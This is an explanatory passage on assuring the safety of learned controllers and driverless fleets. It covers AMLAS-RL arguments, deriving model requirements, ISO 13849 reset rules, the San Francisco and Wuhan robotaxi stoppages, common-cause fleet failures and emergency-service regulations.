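| Scope | The developers know how the controller could cause harm | It sets speed and steering; a collision above 0.5 m/s can injure someone |
| Requirements | A controller that meets its requirements prevents this harm | It must stay 0.3 m from obstacles in 999 of 1,000 runs |
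| Data | Its experience covers the conditions of use | Simulated layouts include wet floors, narrow gaps and the sensor noise of the real vehicle |
| Learning | Training favours what the requirements demand | A collision costs more than the controller can gain by taking a risk |
| Verification | The trained controller meets the requirements | No violation in 3,000 new simulated layouts |
| Deployment | The real vehicle behaves like the simulated one | No violation in 300 runs on a real floor |

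Setting out the argument this way exposes problems that a single test result would not reveal. Suppose that in the learning stage the controller earns 1 point for each second it saves and loses 10 for a collision. A shortcut that saves 5 seconds but causes a collision in 1 of 5 attempts earns 5 points and loses 2 on average, so training favours it. For training to discourage a shortcut that saves 5 seconds with even a 1-in-1,000 risk of collision, the penalty has to exceed 5,000 points. A penalty that large may teach the controller to keep the vehicle stationary.

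The last two rows also show a gap between the simulated and real evidence. By the rule of 3 ÷ p, the 3,000 simulated runs support a claim of 1 violation in 1,000 runs, while the 300 real runs support only 1 in 100. The tenfold difference depends on the simulator, so the right question for an assessor is how the developers know that the simulated floor is slippery enough.

AMLAS-RL treats the argument as iterative. If verification reveals a weakness, the developers may have to change the reward or the simulated conditions, train again and revise the earlier claims. They also need new test layouts each time, because otherwise they gradually adapt the controller to the test and its results no longer show how the controller would perform elsewhere.

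The danger of an assurance case is that its writers start by assuming the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who wrote it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was already safe. A developer may make the same assumption about a robot that has completed 3,000 perfect simulated runs. An assurance case is more useful if somebody independent tries to refute it and if it states which observations would prove it wrong.

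### From a system target to a model requirement

The table's threshold of 999 successful runs in 1,000 was an assumption. A sounder method is to derive the model's requirement from the accepted risk of the whole system. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, observed that safety cases for automated cars state requirements for the vehicle, while those for perception models address the model's performance, and that no argument connected the two. They proposed a template for such an argument.

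The arm at the shared workbench shows how such a derivation works. Suppose the accepted rate is one strike on a worker's hand in a million hours. The worker reaches across the bench 10 times an hour, and in 1 of 20 reaches the arm would hit the hand if the model missed it. The model may then miss a reach with a probability of at most

10⁻⁶ ÷ (10 × 1/20) = 2 × 10⁻⁶

Developers usually evaluate a vision model picture by picture. Suppose the camera takes five pictures before it is too late to stop, and one detection is enough. If misses in successive pictures were independent, a miss rate of m per picture would be acceptable when m⁵ ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁶, or m ≤ 7 per cent, which many existing models could meet.

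The result is far too optimistic. If 1 worker's hand in 1,000 is in a dark glove that the model misses in every picture, the model misses at least 1 reach in 1,000, which is 500 times the limit. Its average miss rate could still be well below 7 per cent. The developer should therefore state the requirement per reach, not per picture, and set separate limits for groups such as gloved hands, so that good results for bare hands can't hide poor results for gloved ones.

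Testing the limit per reach directly takes 3 ÷ (2 × 10⁻⁶), or 1.5 million, independent reaches without a miss. At 10 reaches an hour, one workbench would need 17 years of continuous operation. The derivation shows the designer what the model would have to achieve, and sometimes that another safe state is needed. If the arm moves so slowly and gently that a strike only startles the worker, the model can be allowed to miss a hand more often.

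### Whether to allow learning in the safety function

Many safety engineers conclude that learned models should stay outside the safety function, as in the fenced cell. Developers can then update a model without repeating the safety assessment.

However, conventional protection cannot make some important distinctions. A light curtain at the entrance to a packing machine stops the machine for a pallet as well as for a person. Engineers therefore often suspend the curtain while a pallet passes, and someone may walk in beside the load. A trained model that distinguishes people from pallets could reduce this risk even if it missed 1 person in 100. Rejecting the model because it can't meet SIL 2 would leave people unprotected while the curtain is suspended. This supports the case for admitting learned models under extra requirements, because they should be compared with the protection people would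 otherwise get.

Their position also has weaknesses. Once a model counts as a safety function, a manufacturer can use it as a reason to remove the fence. The extra requirements may also mostly produce documents. A team can describe its data carefully, test on new images, write a persuasive assurance case and still have a model that fails to detect dark gloves.

For machines that are harmless when stopped, it is probably better to let the learned model request stops but never cancel one, and to rely on it for only a modest share of the risk reduction. In the packing machine, the existing sensors could still trigger a stop for anything that doesn't match the outline of a pallet, while the model looks for people beside the load. Supporting a claim that the model misses at most 1 in 100 of these people takes about 300 tests without a failure. The tests must involve people the other sensors would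 miss, such as someone crouching behind the pallet, because the model adds no protection where those sensors already work.

This division works less well where stopping is itself dangerous, because a false alarm from the model can then cause an accident. It also assumes that a conventional sensor can provide most of the protection, which is not true for pedestrians at the kerb in city traffic. If a driverless car is going too fast to stop for anyone who might step out, its safety depends on a learned prediction, however the manufacturer defines the safety function.

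## Leaving the safe state and many vehicles stopping at once

A robot arm that has stopped safely becomes dangerous again when it restarts. Suppose a worker walks through the light curtain to pick up a dropped casting and crouches behind the bin. The curtain detects people only while they are crossing it, so if the arm restarted as soon as the beams cleared, it could hit him.

### Reset and restart on machines

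ISO 13849 requires a stop to remain in force until it is safe to restart. Someone has to reset the safety function and then give a separate start command. The reset must be deliberate and must not move anything by itself. It only allows the controls to accept the start command.

The reset button has to be outside the danger zone, where the person pressing it can see that nobody is inside. If the bin hides part of the cell, the designer can add a second button in the hidden corner. The worker presses that one first, then has a limited time to leave and press the one outside the fence. Under the 2015 edition, the controls respond when the button is released, so a jammed or taped-down button can't keep resetting the system.

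Emergency stops follow the same principle. Releasing the stop button allows a restart but must not cause one. A machine that has lost power must also stay stopped when the power returns, if an unexpected start could hurt someone.

A machine should not restart just because a fault has cleared. A loose cable in a robot's arm may reconnect once the arm stops shaking, then disconnect as soon as it moves again. ISO 13849 allows an automatic restart only where no hazardous situation can arise, for example at an opening that a worker can put a hand through but can't climb through.

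Resetting a machine also doesn't correct its learned controller. If the arm stopped because it tried to pick up a toolbox that was too heavy, it will probably try again after the reset, so the worker has to remove the toolbox first.

### Who may restart a stopped car

An automated car has no fence and no reset button outside it, so the road rules rely on other checks.

| Rule | What must happen before the car drives on |
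|---|---|
| ISO 23793-1 | A person must interact with the system |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The car's self-checks, an operator or both must confirm that the cause of the stop is gone |
| German rules | A remote operator checks the manoeuvre that the car proposes and accepts it or chooses another |
| Swiss rules | The same, but if the car can't move off by itself, only a driver on the spot may move it |

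Kröger and Brettin compare these rules and quote the EU's condition, which contains an ambiguous "or/and". Read literally, this wording lets a car decide on its own that it may continue, which the ISO standard does not allow.

The EU condition is also narrower than the one for a robot cell, because it concerns the cause of the stop rather than the people nearby. A car that stopped for fog could detect that the fog has lifted but miss a child sitting against its rear bumper. In the Cruise collision, a self-check would have found no fault while the woman was still under the car. A sensible rule would require checking both the cause of the stop and the area around the vehicle, as the machinery standard does for robot cells.

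### The remote operator's choices

Most work on the minimal risk condition only covers what happens until the car stops. Kröger and Brettin consider what happens after the stop, for privately owned cars. They sort nearly 30 possible causes of a stop into three groups, because the right next step depends on the cause.

| Group | Examples | What the operator has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Driving failure within the ODD | Accident, broken sensor, lost radio link, flash ice | Can the car still move safely, at least for a short distance? |
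| Limit of the ODD reached | No driver takes over, sensor data is unreliable | Has the condition passed, and will it soon return? |
| Not considered in the design | Temporary orders, unforeseen combinations of events, misbehaving passengers | Can the trip continue at all? |

The groups overlap. A fog bank is in the first group but could just as well mark the limit of the ODD, and passengers' behaviour appears in both the first and the third. The operator may not know the cause immediately, so the grouping is more useful as a checklist for designers than as a guide during an incident.

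The operator can leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or let it limp to a better place, such as the shoulder or the next exit. At the invented rate of 0.02 serious crashes an hour from the comparison of stopping places, a car that waits 15 minutes in a motorway lane has a 1 in 200 chance of a serious crash. Limping to the shoulder is worthwhile if the chance of a crash on the way is clearly below that. The invented rate on the shoulder is 0.0002 an hour, so an hour's wait there carries a risk of only 1 in 5,000, and the same car should usually stay.

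Kröger and Brettin find that the rules give operators little help with such decisions. The rules require confirmation that the cause is gone, but provide no procedure for removing a car that is still defective. They also don't specify what to do after a partial failure, such as the loss of one of two power supplies. The EU leaves the instructions to the manufacturer's operating manual.

Kröger and Brettin worked through five of the causes with up to eight experts in two brainstorming sessions, using chains of yes/no questions. In most cases the car could stop safely, but in some it would have kept driving in conditions it was not designed for. Many chains ended with the operator temporarily sending a partly defective car back into traffic. The exercise did not include probabilities, so it can show that these situations are possible but not how common they are.

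Kröger and Brettin doubt that a person can reliably make the hardest decisions. After hours of monotony, the operator suddenly has to understand an unfamiliar scene, perhaps while responsible for several cars. The operator relies mainly on information from the stopped car, whose sensors may be the reason it stopped. Sometimes staying and moving both carry an unacceptable risk, which could also create legal problems for the operator. Kröger and Brettin call the arrangement paradoxical, since developers automated driving partly to remove human error. They still consider remote and on-site help indispensable while these cars are new.

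Their analysis covers one car at a time. They add that fleets create further problems, such as a shoulder too small for all the cars that need it.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights at major junctions in San Francisco. The failure affected 130,000 customers at its peak, and videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Fortune (2025).

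The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm its decision before it goes. So many cars did this at once that the requests piled up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

A rough model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars, and 20 staff each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour in total. On a normal day, each car asks once in two hours, which makes 400 requests an hour. In a blackout, each car asks four times per hour of driving. The full fleet would then make 3,200 requests an hour, but a car that is waiting doesn't make new ones. The queue therefore settles where the cars still driving make exactly as many requests as the staff can answer:

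cars still driving = 1,200 ÷ 4 = 300

The other 500 wait an average of 25 minutes (500 ÷ 1,200 hours). If the cars send requests half as often, 200 wait, for an average of 10 minutes. To keep up with all 3,200 requests, the company would need 54 people on duty instead of 20.

Waymo chose to reduce the number of confirmation requests. It had introduced them as a precaution when the service was small. After the blackout, it began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check. Whether that matters depends on how often staff rejected a car's proposed action. Waymo has not said how often that happened, how many cars got stuck or how long the delays were.

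During the outage, the company also paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. This is in effect a safe state for the fleet, with the cars parked off the road and leaving a few at a time. It works only while the cars can still receive the order and reach a parking place. Stanford CIS, which published Smith's critique of the minimal risk condition, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

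### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of busy roads in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. (Caixin Global, *Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis suffer mass malfunction on Wuhan roads*, 2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped (Reuters, in The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*). The fleet had more than 1,000 cars (Singh, *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*).

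The police reported no injuries. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into fast traffic, and local media reported waits of nearly two hours. Videos showed other vehicles running into the stopped cars, according to Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. The company's staff, like the cars, were apparently unprepared for 100 simultaneous stops. One passenger said that the emergency button in his car repeatedly cut him off and that he called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered (凤凰网, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营*, 2026).

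The exact cause is still uncertain. The police spoke of a "system failure", and a recorded message in one car gave a "network issue" as the cause. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a later commentary from 凤凰网, states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered their minimal-risk strategy of stopping on the spot. This fits the recorded message, but the commentary doesn't give a source for the claim.

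If the explanation is right, each car did what its designers intended, but together they blocked the ring road. Their sensors, steering and brakes were presumably working, so the cars could have driven to a side street if their software had allowed it.

S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reports that regulators in China stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles after the incident. A draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, requires a car to handle the situation with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails. Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April and had reportedly resumed it in three districts by early August.

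### When one cause stops a whole fleet

Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) treats both incidents as a weakness of centralised cloud systems. That may explain the Wuhan incident, but in San Francisco the cars apparently still had their connection and were waiting for people to respond. Both incidents are common-cause failures, in which a single event disables many things that were supposed to fail separately. The event can be a lost network, a power cut, a faulty software update or an error in a learned model that every car runs.

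IEC 61508 uses a factor β for this when it assesses redundant channels. It is the share of failures with a common cause. The same idea works for a fleet:

rate of shared stops = β × rate of all stops per car

Suppose each of 500 cars stops once in 1,000 hours and stays stopped for half an hour. If the stops are independent, an average of 0.25 cars are stopped at any time, and 100 will practically never be stopped at once. Now suppose that 1 per cent of each car's stops come from a cause that stops all 500. The whole fleet then stops once in 100,000 hours, or about every 11 years. Each car still stops once in 1,000 hours, so an engineer could not detect the shared cause from the average stop rate per car.

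A mass stop is worse than the same number of separate stops, partly because there are too few recovery crews to reach every car at once. If 10 crews each need half an hour per car, they clear 100 cars in five hours, and a car stands for 2.75 hours on average, compared with half an hour when the stops are separate. At an invented rate of 0.02 serious crashes per hour for each stopped car, 100 separate stops would lead to one serious crash, and 100 simultaneous stops to 5.5. The figure of 5.5 is probably too high for a real city, because traffic slows down when enough cars block the road. Slower traffic makes collisions less severe, but it also delays ambulances.

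Suppose a stopped car has a 2 per cent chance of being on an ambulance's route. If 100 cars stop at random places, the chance that at least one is on the route is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. An ambulance driver can usually get round one stopped car, but not if another one blocks the detour.

A stop that is acceptable for one car may therefore be unacceptable for a hundred. A car that has lost its connection can't detect whether the rest of the fleet has lost it too, so its designer has to choose an assumption beforehand. The cautious one is that every car has lost its connection. A car whose sensors and brakes still work should then clear the traffic lane before it stops, even if stopping at once would be slightly less risky for that car alone. The operator also needs enough free kerb for the cars, which is 700 metres for 100 cars at 7 metres each.

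Restarting a fleet raises the same problem as resetting a robot cell, since someone should first check that nobody is in the way. If five operators take two minutes to check each car, they need 40 minutes for 100 cars. There will be pressure to restart all of them with one command as soon as the network returns, but this would skip the checks. If operators have to use such a command, they should send it first to cars whose working sensors confirm that nobody is close.

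### Rules on blocking emergency services

On 8 July 2026, the head of the US road safety regulator wrote to developers of driverless cars about what he called a clear pattern of interference with police, firefighters and ambulances (NHTSA, 2026). He wrote that the cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. He called the cars' inability to handle these scenes a "functional insufficiency", the term ISO 21448 uses for hazards without a malfunction, and rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare edge cases.

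The letter asks developers to make the problem a priority and announces meetings with them by the end of the month. It sets no technical requirements, although NHTSA can still order recalls. NHTSA's press release *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* adds that the agency has started work on national performance standards and new safety guidance.

California has more specific rules. Its motor vehicle department adopted them in April, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. An amended text of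 the underlying bill, LegiScan's *CA AB1777*, also calls for a two-way voice link in every car, so that a firefighter beside it can talk to a remote operator.

Local emergency officials can also declare an area closed to driverless cars. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The definition in the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* refers to issuing this direction, so cars may still be in the area after two minutes.

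An order to leave should work well for a fire on one street while the fleet is running normally. It would help much less in a stoppage like Wuhan's, because it travels over the connection that the cars have lost. The company could also miss the 30-second limit in such a stoppage, because if it is staffed for a few calls a day, it could receive hundreds in an hour. An assessor should ask whether the company can meet the limit with a tenth of its fleet stuck. The manual override is more robust if it works without the network.

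*Texas begins enforcement of commercial automated vehicle requirements* (San Saba News) reports that commercial operators of automated vehicles in Texas have needed state authorisation since 28 May 2026. Operators must certify that each vehicle can achieve a minimal risk condition after a system failure and that the state police department has their emergency response plan, according to the Texas motor vehicle department (TxDMV, 2026). A car that stops in a traffic lane can be in a minimal risk condition, so the certification could still be true if a hundred cars stopped and blocked a motorway.

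According to TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), the department may act against an operator only if a vehicle is running in a way that could cause serious bodily injury. The definition of serious bodily injury includes a substantial risk of death, so the rule might cover a vehicle that blocks an ambulance carrying a critically ill patient. The rule would be harder to apply to a car that only holds up traffic, even though an ambulance could be next in the queue.

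### What the crash statistics leave out

Waymo's researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers on similar roads, and found about 85 per cent fewer crashes in which someone was seriously injured or killed. The company did the research itself, and such crashes are rare enough to leave a wide margin of error, but the difference is too large to dismiss. If the difference holds up, taking the cars off the road permanently because of an occasional mass stop could easily cause more injuries than it prevents.

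These statistics count only crashes, so they miss much of the harm that a stopped car can do. If a driver runs into a stalled robotaxi, the crash goes on the robotaxi's record, but if she swerves around it and hits a cyclist, that crash may not. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance by three minutes, there is no crash to count. Without resuscitation, a person's chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points a minute, so that delay could matter as much as a serious collision.

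Averages over millions of miles are also a poor guide to rare events that affect a whole fleet. A company could have an excellent record for years before a network failure during an earthquake stopped all its cars on roads that people urgently needed.

California has begun to collect some of the missing data. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company applying for its first permit to deploy Level 4 cars to report every time a vehicle became immobilised in the previous 12 months. If those reports include times and places, researchers could match them with ambulance dispatch records and estimate how many minutes the stopped cars delayed ambulances.
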